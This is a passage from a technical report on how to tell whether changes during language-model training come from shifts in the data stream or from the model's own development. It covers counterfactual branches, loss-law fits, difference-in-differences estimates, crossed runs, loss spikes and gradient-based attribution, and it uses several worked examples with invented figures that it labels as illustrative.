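Without the branch, a researcher would have attributed the whole rise to SlimPajama and overstated its effect by 40 per cent at the lower rate and 80 per cent at the higher one. The subtraction is rough, because the two runs may have peaked at different steps. Both also started with a fresh optimiser state, which may have caused part of the rise on the Pile. Still, doubling the learning rate added 0.10 to the rise whether or not the data changed, which is strong evidence that the rate has its own effect.

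The 2023 experiment also found a pattern that may help when no branch exists. While the model continued training on the Pile, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the Pile and on SlimPajama rose and fell together in a nearly linear relationship. This did not happen when it trained on SlimPajama. The researchers suggest that re-warming the learning rate pushes the model out of a minimum, and that the model returns to it as the rate falls. A rise in old-data loss with a proportional rise in new-data loss therefore suggests that the learning rate is the cause, though the evidence comes from one model and two similar datasets.

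Developers can also avoid re-warming. *Simple and Scalable Strategies* proposes "infinite" schedules, in which the learning rate warms up once, falls to a moderate constant value and stays there through every change of dataset. A short final decay produces a finished model whenever one is needed. In *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025), models trained on general web text and then on code under such a schedule ended with a lower loss on the web text than a model on the usual cosine schedule. These schedules are useful to researchers mainly because they can start a branch at any point in the constant phase without having to account for a change in the learning rate.

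### Fitting the missing curve

A formula can replace a branch if it predicts the loss on unchanged data accurately. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* provides one for continual pre-training, in which an existing model trains further on a large new dataset. The researchers used models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. All the models trained first on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Most then moved to Knowledge-Pile, and some of the smallest to Pile of Law, a set of legal texts that differs more from FineWeb. Their formula for the loss is

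$$
L=\underbrace{L_0+A\,(S_{\text{old}}+S)^{-\alpha}-C_1R_{\text{old}}-C_2R}_{\text{training without a shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{B\big(1-(1+ES)^{-\beta}\big)}_{\text{shift}} .
$$

The first part is the no-shift formula from the first section, with the sum of learning rates split into $S_{\text{old}}$ before the shift and $S$ since then. This sum measures how much a model has trained better than the number of steps does, because a step at a tiny learning rate hardly moves the weights. $L_0$ is the floor that this part of the loss approaches, and $A$ and $\alpha$ set how quickly it gets there. In one of the published fits, $A$ is 0.48 and $\alpha$ is 0.51. A model that trained for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002 before the shift has $S_{\text{old}}=4$. Another 15,000 steps at that rate add 3, and with these values the formula predicts that the loss falls by about 0.06 nats.

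$R_{\text{old}}$ and $R$ similarly divide the earlier $S_2$, the term for annealing (lowering the learning rate). Each is a double sum over the steps of its phase,

$$
R=\sum_{i}\sum_{k\le i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{\,i-k},\qquad \lambda=0.999 ,
$$

so every cut goes on lowering the loss for roughly the next thousand steps. An immediate cut from 0.0002 to zero eventually brings $R$ to 0.2. With the fitted coefficient of about 0.28, that lowers the loss by 0.056 nats. A rise in the learning rate has the opposite sign, so the formula also predicts a higher loss after re-warming. For the rise from 0.00003 to 0.0003 in the table above it gives 0.076 nats, against the measured 0.10. The constants come from a different model and dataset, so only the rough size of the match means anything.

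The shift term is zero at the moment of the shift and approaches $B$ as training goes on. $E$ sets how soon it starts to grow, and $\beta$ sets how slowly it levels off. The term is positive for loss on old data, because the model forgets, and negative for loss on new data.

To isolate this term, the researchers trained a model on FineWeb throughout, with the same learning rates as the model that switched, and subtracted the two loss curves. They also trained a model on the new dataset from scratch. The switched model's loss moved away from the FineWeb model's curve and towards the curve of the model trained from scratch. So the formula did not remove the need for a counterfactual run, but it may allow a few such runs to cover many shifts.

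As an illustration, take $B=0.5$, $E=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $S=3$. The shift term is

$$
0.5\,\big(1-(1+3)^{-0.5}\big)=0.5\times 0.5=0.25 .
$$

If the loss on old data has risen by 0.15 but would have fallen by 0.10 on unchanged data, the shift-induced term in the three-term formula is +0.25 and the intrinsic term is −0.10. Someone who looked only at the observed curve would conclude that the model had forgotten a little and learned nothing of general use.

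The two parts can also combine into a curve that looks like a stage. Suppose that the loss without a shift is $0.6\,(1+S)^{-0.5}$ plus a constant, and that the shift term is $0.2\,(1-(1+15S)^{-0.5})$. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the loss is 0.05 above its starting value 1,000 steps after the shift and 0.03 below it after 5,000 steps. The loss rises and then falls even though each part moves in only one direction. The experiments showed that old-data loss can behave this way when the shift is weak or the first phase of training was short. A turning point in the loss after a shift is therefore poor evidence that the model reorganised internally.

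### How far to trust the fit

For one set of schedules, the formula accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variance in loss on old data and 99.9 per cent on new data. It also predicted the loss curves for schedules left out of the fitting. But the differences of interest here are small. If the fitted losses had a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, a formula that explained 99.4 per cent of their variance would still leave typical errors of about 0.008 nats.

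The more serious difficulty is that, without a branch, measurements after the shift show only the sum of the two parts, both of which depend on $S$. The fit can separate them only by extending the curve from before the shift, so any error in that extension ends up in the shift term. If the old curve would have flattened sooner than the formula predicts, the fit overstates both the intrinsic improvement and the damage from the new data. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) warns that an apparent power law may end when the model has used up the range of slowly learned patterns that produced it.

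Such extensions sometimes hold far beyond the fitted range. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, a law for a measure of performance on long texts was fitted on smaller budgets and accurately predicted a larger model's path up to about 100 billion tokens, more than eight times the largest budget in the fit. This result is encouraging mainly for smooth averages like that measure.

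The sum of learning rates is also an imperfect measure of training progress, though theory supports it in a simpler setting. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives loss curves for arbitrary schedules from this sum, which it calls "intrinsic time". However, an update of a given size has less effect on large weights than on small ones, and weights change in size during training. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that a law based on an effective learning rate also held for a method of controlling weight size that was not included in the fit. If new data makes the weights grow faster, the sum of nominal learning rates may overstate how far training has progressed.

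The part labelled as training without a shift also contains a little of the new data's effect. After the shift, it uses the annealing coefficient $C_2$, which differs from $C_1$ because the model now anneals on different data. In the published fit for FineWeb, the coefficients are 0.280 and 0.263. With $R=0.2$, the difference comes to 0.003 nats. This is negligible there, but it belongs in the shift-induced term.

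For models whose training details are secret, the researchers fitted $S_{\text{old}}$ as an extra parameter and replaced the unknown old data with a public web collection. The formula still predicted the later loss of LLaMA 3.2 1B, an open language model, as it trained on legal texts. This is useful for planning a run, but it is much weaker evidence of intrinsic development, because the reference distribution is unknown and the "unchanged" curve describes performance on substitute data.

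### Does the starting checkpoint matter?

The shift term seems not to depend on when the shift occurs, which is the most useful finding for diagnosis. When the researchers switched datasets at several points of a run with a constant learning rate, the curves of extra loss nearly coincided. The curves also nearly coincided across models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion weights, though the researchers stress that this need not hold for much larger models. If both patterns hold, a laboratory could measure the shift term once, on a small model, and subtract it from the loss of a large one.

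Research on fine-tuning gives reasons for caution. Fine-tuning is a shorter, more specialised form of further training, usually on example conversations or instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, and found that weight changes of equal size caused more forgetting in checkpoints with more pre-training. This report calls such a dependence on the model's state an interaction.

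Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this to the falling learning rate. In theory, plain gradient descent moves a model into ever sharper regions, where the loss curves more steeply around the weights, until the sharpness $h$ reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.00002 raises this limit from 10,000 to 100,000. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $d$ in the sharpest direction raises the loss by $hd^2/2$, so the same movement could do ten times as much damage after the cut. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that language models follow this theory, since their optimisers and batches differ from the ones it assumes. But *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), with more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning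 experiments, also identified the final decay of the learning rate as critical to how much a model later forgets.

The two sets of results can both be right. The overlapping curves came from starting points at one constant learning rate, where the limit on sharpness stayed the same, whereas the fine-tuning results concern models whose learning rate had fallen. Even *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* reports that models that have been annealed less reach a lower loss on the new data. So it is reasonable to reuse a shift term between checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of a run, but risky to apply it to a shift during or after the final decay. Many developers bring in new data at that stage, and a real branch is then worth the extra compute.

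### From average loss to internal structure

Any number can be split this way. If a head's refined LLC is 18 on the stream and 14 in the old-data branch, the shift-induced part is 4. The loss formula adds to this subtraction the claim that the shift-induced part follows the same curve from every starting point, which the experiments tested only for average loss.

There is little reason to expect the same of internal structure. In the first section's example, whether text full of repeated names produced induction heads depended on the starting checkpoint, yet the effect on average loss could be almost the same from each checkpoint. A narrow skill may change average loss by only 0.008 nats, as in the earlier probe example, and the fitting error estimated above is about that large. Two models' shift curves can therefore overlap as closely as the published ones even when one model has a skill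 the other lacks.

Perplexity can also fall smoothly during further training while a model changes rapidly inside. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three language models on recent revisions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages and tested them after every pass through the pages. Perplexity fell steadily, but factual recall went up and down. In the 7-billion-weight model OLMo, recall peaked at up to 49 per cent after the second pass and declined within a few more. In the smallest model, the researchers also traced the internal connections involved in recalling facts. Most of the original connections had been replaced by others after one pass, with no comparable change in the perplexity curve. These models saw a small corpus many times, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so ordinary pre-training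 may be less erratic.

Models with the same loss can still differ in internal structure. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at several learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had moved further from their original internal representations and did worse on six tests of general ability. So even if a fitted curve perfectly predicted the loss a model would have reached had it trained on unchanged data, it would not determine that model's internal representations or general abilities.

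For internal measurements, then, the branch is hard to replace. One could at least check whether additivity holds by starting a pair of runs from each of several checkpoints, one on old data and one on new, then subtracting the old-data curve from the new-data curve in each pair and plotting the differences together. If the differences in, say, the LLC of one head overlap as those in loss did, a single measured curve might work for other checkpoints too. If they don't overlap, the effect depends on the state of the model and each shift needs its own branch.

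### Inferring the comparison from one run

Often the data shifted long ago and nobody can afford another training run. Economists have a similar problem, because they cannot rerun a country's history without its new minimum wage. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the policy affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not.

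Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied it to training data. They asked how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of the texts that the model trained on at step $g$. The log-likelihood is minus the total loss over a text, so higher is better. Let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the average for held-out texts. The estimate is

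$$
\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).
$$

If the trained texts gain 20 nats between the two checkpoints and the held-out texts gain 12, then 8 of the 20 nats come from training on the trained texts themselves. Those texts would have gained the other 12 anyway, from training on the rest of the stream. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the length used in the experiments, 8 nats is only 0.004 nats per token.

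An effect this small would be undetectable if we directly compared trained and held-out texts at one checkpoint. Lesci and colleagues sampled about 100 texts for every 1,000 training steps, and 2,000 held-out texts. If the loss varies between texts by 0.6 nats per token, the standard error of the direct comparison is about 126 nats. Subtracting each text's score at an earlier checkpoint removes most of this variation. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.9999, the standard error falls to 1.8 nats. The correlation must be this high because the texts differ so much in difficulty, and it will be lower between distant checkpoints.

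The researchers computed the estimate for every combination of training step and later checkpoint, and called the resulting grid a memorisation profile. They did this for the Pythia models, eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights that trained on the same data in the same order. Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer. The smallest model showed no lasting effect, and in the others the average effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had seen a text. The immediate effect followed the learning rate, but at the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent texts had the strongest remaining effect. The researchers suspect that the large updates early in training overwrite more of what came before than the small updates towards the end. A change in how strongly texts affect a model can therefore reflect the learning-rate schedule rather than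 a developmental stage.

### The assumptions on a changing stream

The method makes two assumptions. *Parallel trends* means the trained texts would have improved as much as the held-out ones if the model had not trained on them. *No anticipation* means training on a text has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions are easy to defend in a shuffled, stationary stream, because chance alone decides which texts the model trains on and when.

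The no-anticipation assumption is harder to satisfy on a changing stream. News outlets report the same event over several days, so a model may have learned most of an article from similar ones before it trains on the article itself. If the model gains 5 of the 8 nats this way before the baseline checkpoint, the estimate falls to 3. Lesci and colleagues used a deduplicated version of the Pile, which helps, but deduplication does not remove different articles about the same event.

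The problem with parallel trends is clearest when the whole source is new. Suppose German enters an English stream. The invented figures below show the average gain per text, in nats, over the same number of steps. The right-hand column comes from an old-data branch, which a researcher with only one run would not have.

| Texts | Actual run | Old-data branch |
|---|---|---|
| German, used for training in the actual run | 20 | 2 |
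| German, held out | 12 | 2 |
| English, held out | −3 | 4 |

The estimate is again 8 nats with held-out German as the control. If developers chose the held-out German texts at random before training on the rest, this is a sound estimate of what the model gained from the particular texts it trained on. Using held-out English as the control gives 23 nats, but that comparison is unjustified because English and German texts would not have followed parallel trends.

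The held-out German texts gained 12 nats in the actual run and would have gained 2 without any German in the stream, so the source-wide effect of German is 10 nats. Comparing held-out German with held-out English in the single run gives 15 instead, for two reasons. English would have gained 2 nats more than German on unchanged data, which lowers the estimate by 2. But the German data also affected the control group by making the model worse at English. This left the English texts 7 nats below where they would have been, which raises the estimate by 7.

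Plotting both groups at several checkpoints before the shift is a sensible precaution. If held-out German and English already follow different paths, the parallel-trends assumption is implausible. Similar paths are weaker evidence, because German data could still affect the English results once it arrives.

A control from the same new source avoids both errors, but it also removes the effect being measured. What the model has learned about German improves its predictions on all German texts, whether it trained on them or not, and the subtraction cancels this shared improvement. The shift produced 10 of the 12 nats that cancel, and the other 2 would have come anyway. Separating these amounts requires an old-data branch or a credible estimate of one.

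## Swap data streams and model states

In a single training run, every step has one training age (the number of steps so far) and one data date (its batch's position in the stream). If code enters the stream at step 20,000 and the model changes at step 21,000, the cause could be the code that arrived 1,000 steps earlier or the 21,000 steps of training so far. That run alone can't separate the two explanations, because each training age occurs with only one data date.

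Developers often make other changes at the same step as the data change. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models, the largest of which moved to a new data mixture after 210,000 steps. Its developers also discarded the optimiser state and re-warmed the learning rate at that point. The training loss averaged 0.88 before the move and 1.10 just after it, but the two averages come from different text. Researchers need several runs that combine these changes in different ways to separate their effects.

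### A two-by-two example

A crossed design trains a model on every combination of the factors under study. Suppose that streams A and B draw on the same sources, but code enters A at step 20,000 and B at step 30,000. Two sets of initial weights train on each stream with the same learning-rate schedule. In this invented example, the loss on repeated random tokens drops sharply at these steps:

| | Stream A (code from 20,000) | Stream B (code from 30,000) |
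|---|---|---|
| Initial weights 1 | 21,000 | 31,000 |
| Initial weights 2 | 21,400 | 31,400 |

Delaying the code by 10,000 steps delays the drop by 10,000 steps, while changing the initial weights moves it by only 400, so the drop follows the data. If the drop came near step 24,000 in all four runs, its timing would not depend on when the code arrived. Code could not be a precondition for the drop either, because the models trained on stream B would change 6,000 steps before they received any code.

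The table also gives the interaction. If $T_{ij}$ is the step of the drop for initial weights $i$ on stream $j$, then

$$
I = T_{2B}-T_{1B}-T_{2A}+T_{1A} = 31{,}400-31{,}000-21{,}400+21{,}000 = 0 ,
$$

so the choice of weights matters equally on both streams.

Code and training age may both be necessary. Suppose the drop comes 1,000 steps after the model has both seen code and formed previous-token heads, and the heads form at step 25,000. The drop would then come at step 26,000 on stream A and 31,000 on stream B, so delaying the code by 10,000 steps would delay the drop by only 5,000. But the same numbers would result if each step of delay in the code delayed the drop by half a step, with no need for the heads. Training on a stream that introduces code at step 10,000 could distinguish the two explanations. The drop would stay at 26,000 if the heads are necessary, and move to 21,000 if the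 half-step explanation is right.

With only four runs, both runs on A would come first by chance one time in six, so the conclusion depends on the size of the gap, 10,000 steps against 400. Detecting a smaller effect would require more sets of weights, and measuring an interaction would require repeated runs of each combination.

The design doesn't show that code in particular caused the drop. When code enters a stream, it displaces other text, and perhaps any unfamiliar material would have the same effect. A stream that introduces French instead of code at step 20,000 would test this.

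### Moving the start date or the order

If a stream follows the calendar, nobody can make May's news arrive in March, but researchers can start models at different dates. Suppose that the stream supplies 10,000 training steps a month, and that one model starts at the beginning of January and another at the beginning of April. The timing of a change then depends on its cause:

| Cause of the change | January model | April model |
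|---|---|---|
| Data that arrives at the start of May | May, at age 40,000 | May, at age 10,000 |
| A training age of 40,000 steps | May, at age 40,000 | August, at age 40,000 |
| The May data and an age of at least 20,000 steps | May, at age 40,000 | June, at age 20,000 |

The January model changes at the same moment in every row, so only the April model's results can distinguish the causes. Both models should train at a constant learning rate after their warm-up, so that effects of the schedule do not look like effects of age.

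The start date may have an effect of its own, because the April model has never seen the text from January to March. This creates a problem that demographers know from separating the effects of age, period and birth cohort. Let $a$ be the age, $d$ the date and $c$ the start date, so that $a=d-c$. If a measured value is the sum of an effect of each, then for any number $k$,

$$
f(a)+g(d)+h(c)=\big[f(a)+ka\big]+\big[g(d)-kd\big]+\big[h(c)+kc\big],
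$$

because $ka-kd+kc=0$. One can therefore reassign a steady improvement with age to the other two factors, and the data will fit equally well. The ambiguity concerns only straight-line trends. No straight line can absorb a sudden jump, so staggered starts are better at dating a stage than at explaining slow progress.

Researchers who have stored the whole stream can also reorder it. With three blocks of data X, Y and Z, the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY put each block in each position once. A change that occurs during Y in every order follows the data, while one that always occurs in the middle third of training follows the model's age. Reordering also changes what the model has learned before it reaches each block. For example, if Y has its effect only after X, the change won't occur in the order YZX.

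### Fifty runs on the Pile

Interpreting any of these designs requires knowing how much the timing varies by chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new versions of the smaller Pythia models, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each new seed changed the initial weights and the order of the text. The training sequences themselves also differ between seeds, because the software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences.

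The researchers summarised each checkpoint's weights with statistics such as their average size and variance, then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. In the models with 160 million weights, the transitions between states came on average at steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a spread across seeds of at most 1,600 steps. The spread was far greater in the largest models. Their first transition came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps even after the researchers excluded two outliers.

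Seeds 3 and 4, the two outliers, were the only runs with loss spikes, and their accuracy on standard tests dropped suddenly. Their sequences of states had begun to differ from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell. Among the remaining runs, models of the same size reached similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual questions. Agreement between two seeds typically ended at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

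van der Wal and colleagues conclude that training is largely stable. Their evidence supports this for changes of seed, but all the runs also shared a dataset and a learning-rate schedule. One measure of how fast the internal representations changed peaked at about step 2,000, when the warm-up ended, and then declined roughly in line with the learning rate. The common schedule may therefore explain part of the common timing. The stream was also stationary throughout, so the runs show how much chance alone can move a transition but not how a shift would move it.

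Each seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the text, so nobody can tell from these runs which one caused the spikes in seeds 3 and 4. The release also includes six runs of the 160-million-weight model that could separate the two at that size, three with only a new data order and three with only new initial weights. If a seed number stands for the same order and the same weights throughout the release, these runs complete three two-by-two tables. For seed 1, the four cells would be the default run, the run with a new order, the run with new weights and the run with both. Anyone could then compute $I$ for each transition without training a model, but the three tables are not independent because they share the default run.

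### Loss spikes and the state of the model

Loss spikes provide more direct evidence of interaction, because developers often return to a checkpoint and train on the same data again. A spike is a sudden rise in the training loss that usually disappears within a few steps. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the developers of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, saw roughly 20 spikes in 2022. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. Skipping the batch worked, but the same batch might have been harmless to a model in a different state. The usual account of the run adds that the developers replayed the same batches from another checkpoint and saw no spike, which would mean that the spikes depended on both the data and the weights.

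*K2-Horizon* documents a similar case in more detail. Near step 199,555, the 375-billion-weight model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but the spike came back. Of six resumed attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within the next four steps. The engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and the new run passed the same point without a spike.

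If the replay used the same batches, as the word implies, those batches were not enough on their own to cause the spike. The two model states must also have differed only subtly, because the longer replay started from the original run's weights and went through the same data. Presumably only accumulated rounding differences separated them by step 199,500. More spikes still followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520, and on the last stretch over forty attempts from one checkpoint failed before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint succeeded. Plausibly, the model had become fragile in general, and the batches affected where it failed.

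The smaller models in the family allow another comparison. Those with 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights received the same batches at every step but had 226 and 33 spikes respectively, counting those in attempts that the developers later discarded. The data cannot explain this difference. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights received batches in a different order, and no model trained on both orders, so one cannot tell whether the 7-billion-weight model's 509 spikes were related to its order.

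Published training logs can omit many spikes. In the first 210,000 steps of the largest model, 184 of the 267 spikes occurred on discarded attempts. A researcher comparing when spikes occurred with when new data arrived would also need the records of those attempts.

Some kinds of text do make spikes more likely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes another open language model, found many long repeated sequences in the batches where spikes had occurred. Removing these sequences made spikes rarer on average, though the same sequence could coincide with a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or under one data order but not after a reshuffle. Changing how the initial weights were set also helped, and eliminated loss spikes in a test designed to produce them quickly. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) likewise attributes spikes to specific combinations of data and optimiser state.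 Its developers skip the update when a spike occurs and mix the same data into later batches, which would make little sense if the data were harmful in every state.

Swapping model states involves the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces loss spikes to periods in which the gradients shrink and this average decays. At the usual decay factor of 0.999 per step, 1,000 steps with almost no gradient reduce the average to 37 per cent of its value. A gradient of normal size then produces an update about 1.65 times as large as before. Lowering the decay factor, so that the average adapts sooner to new gradients, reduced the number of spikes in a model with 187 million weights. To see which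 part of the state a spike depends on, a researcher could take two checkpoints, pair each set of weights with each optimiser state, and train all four combinations on the same batches.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether bad batches cause spikes. The researchers provoked spikes in small models with high learning rates, then skipped the triggering batches and restored an optimiser state from one or two steps earlier, but more spikes followed. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, only one spiked. At the peak of one spike, the loss on a single token was 610 nats, but it fell to 12.7 when the researchers replaced the preceding token with a comma. They suspect that skipping data treats a symptom of an underlying instability in the weights and the optimiser.

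Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which a model trains normally for a long time and then deteriorates permanently. In models with 28 million weights, lower numerical precision in the final layer made this happen sooner, and full precision prevented it for the length of the training runs. Researchers could easily mistake such a failure for a late response to new data. Crossed runs should therefore use the same number format, even if they run on different hardware.

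The loss can spike even when the data don't vary. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a model with two weights and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. If training starts where this loss curves too steeply for the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the weights settle in a flatter region. Whether the spikes of large language models have the same mechanism is still an open question.

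### When a model affects its own data

The designs above assume that a researcher can give any stream to any model, but some learners produce part of their own stream. A reinforcement-learning agent's actions determine what it sees next. Similarly, if a chatbot that trains on its conversations gets better at programming, more programmers may use it, which would raise the share of code in its stream.

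Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, describe learning in general as a loop:

$$
Y_t\sim q_f(\cdot\mid Z_{t-1},X_{t-1}),\qquad X_t\sim p_e(\cdot\mid H_{0:t-1},Y_t),\qquad Z_t\sim u(\cdot\mid Z_{t-1},X_t,Y_t).
$$

The learner produces an output $Y_t$. The environment returns an observation $X_t$, which may depend on $Y_t$ and on the whole history $H$. The learner then updates its state $Z$, which includes its weights and anything else it stores. In ordinary pre-training, the environment's rule $p_e$ does not depend on $Y_t$, so the stream is the same whatever the model does.

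When a model's behavior affects the data it trains on, new data can be a result of development as well as a cause. Suppose an agent learns to finish the first level of a game, begins to see the second, and soon improves sharply. The improvement follows the arrival of new data, but that data arrived only because the agent had learned to finish the first level.

### The tandem experiment

A psychology experiment suggests a way to separate learning from control over the data. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only the one in control developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an equivalent with two neural networks learning to play Atari games.

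Each network estimated the future score for every possible action. The active agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, and the researchers stored what happened. Both networks trained on identical batches of this experience in the same order, but started with different random weights. The passive agent played only during tests.

The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well from the same data that had taught the active agent to do so. After 100 million training steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations, on average across 57 games. According to the researchers, the active agent does better because it corrects its own mistakes. If it overestimates an action, it tries that action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. The passive agent may overestimate an action that the active agent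 rarely takes, and the shared data then contains little that would correct the error.

Several variations support this account:

- **Identical starting weights.** The researchers copied a partly trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy only on the original's play. The copy soon played worse in all but the easiest games.
- **Identical targets.** When the passive network trained towards the same target values as the active one, most of the gap remained.
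- **More training.** Additional updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.
- **Some experience of its own.** When 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent it disappeared.

In the Pythia runs, where the stream did not depend on the model, changing the initial weights and data order usually made little difference to accuracy. Here, new weights made a large difference even though the data was identical. This is an interaction in which the data suits the particular network that produced it.

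A fixed probe of recorded play might well miss the problem, because it would consist mostly of actions that the active agent usually took, and the two networks gave similar estimates for those. The estimates differed mainly for rare actions. In a real game, overestimating a rare action leads the passive agent into situations that the recording hardly covers.

### What a recorded stream controls

When several learners train on one recording, they all receive the same experiences, including every change in those experiences over time. Ostrovski and colleagues recommend this setup for comparing learning algorithms, since no algorithm can gain an advantage by collecting better data. However, a replay only shows how a learner responds to experience it did not generate, which gives little evidence of how it would develop if its own behaviour affected what came next.

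For example, suppose that agents U and V each make a recording while they learn, and that a fresh copy of each also trains on the other's recording. Their final scores, again invented, are:

| | U's recording | V's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Agent U | 100 | 35 |
| Agent V | 40 | 110 |

A researcher with only U's recording would conclude that V is a much worse learner than U, and one with only V's recording would conclude the opposite. When each agent collects its own data, V is better by only 10, whereas the interaction is $100+110-35-40=135$.

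For learners of this kind, intrinsic development has to be defined relative to an environment rather than a data distribution. To test whether the second level of the game caused the agent's improvement, a researcher could copy the agent before it reaches that level, block the level for one copy, and let both keep playing. The blocked copy's data will still change as its play changes, and the researcher should allow this. If both copies improve in the same way, the improvement is intrinsic relative to the blocked game, even though the data changed.

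A replay can then answer the narrower question of whether experience of the second level is enough without control over it. If a passive learner improves in the same way on the recording, the experience was enough. If it fails, the second level might still have been essential, because the tandem results show that a passive learner can fail on data that contains everything an active learner needed.

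Chatbots that learn from their users pose a further difficulty, because nobody can hold the users constant. Developers could randomly assign users to two copies of the model, add the new data to only one copy's training, and let each copy learn from its own users. Random assignment would make the two groups alike at the start, and any later difference in their conversations would be part of the new data's effect. The groups would have to stay separate throughout, because if people switched copies or shared the answers they received, each copy would influence the other's data.

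## Trace the change to training examples

Crossed runs can show that a change depends on new data, but they cannot identify which texts caused it when thousands arrive at every step. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular examples contributed to a behaviour, usually from the checkpoints of a single run.

### The effect of one training step

Under plain gradient descent, a step on the batch $B_t$ moves the weights by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(w_t;B_t)$. If the step is small, the loss on a probe text $z$ changes by about

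$$\ell(w_{t+1};z)-\ell(w_t;z)\approx-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t;z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t;B_t).$$

The probe loss falls when the two gradients point in similar directions. The batch gradient is an average over $b$ examples, so the fall divides into one share per example:

$$a_t(x,z)=\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\ell(w_t;z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t;x).$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the probe gradient is (2, 1). A batch contains two examples with gradients (3, 0) and (−2, 1). Their dot products with the probe gradient are 6 and −3. Because the step averages the two gradients, the first example lowers the probe loss by 0.03, the second raises it by 0.015, and the whole step lowers it by 0.015.

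*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that adds up an example's shares over all the steps that used it. If every step used a single example and the measured changes in loss were exact, the totals for all examples would add up to the whole fall in probe loss. The dot-product approximation was close in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where the predicted and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978. Few developers save the weights at every step, so the practical version computes the dot products only at saved checkpoints.

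Large language models rarely train by plain gradient descent. With Adam, an example's effect also depends on running averages from earlier batches, which makes the division into shares less exact. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the change in loss over a whole batch does not show which of its examples helped and which did harm. The shares can separate the two, but their accuracy depends on how well the approximation holds.

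### Totals by source and date

Adding up the shares of all texts from a source $s$ during a period $P$ gives that source's contribution to the change:

$$C(s,P)=\sum_{t\in P}\;\sum_{x\in B_t\cap s}a_t(x,z).$$

Suppose code enters a stream of web text at step 20,000, and the loss on repeated random tokens then falls much faster than before. With 1,000 texts per step, the totals might be:

| Steps | Source | Texts (millions) | Fall in probe loss | Fall per million texts |
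|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000–20,000 | Web | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20,000–22,000 | Web | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 20,000–22,000 | Code | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The attribution shares add up to the whole fall however it came about, so some data always gets credit, even for intrinsic development such as the induction circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' run. A high score for a text is therefore no evidence that the change would not have happened without the shift. Code contributed 0.20 of the later fall of 0.60, but this does not show that the shift induced a third of that fall.

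The last column of the table is more informative, because a source's contribution can grow either when more of its texts arrive or when each text has more effect. Code contributed because it had newly arrived, whereas web text contributed four times as much as before from fewer texts. The model had changed so that familiar text now had more effect on it. This suggests intrinsic development, but training on the code may have caused the change.

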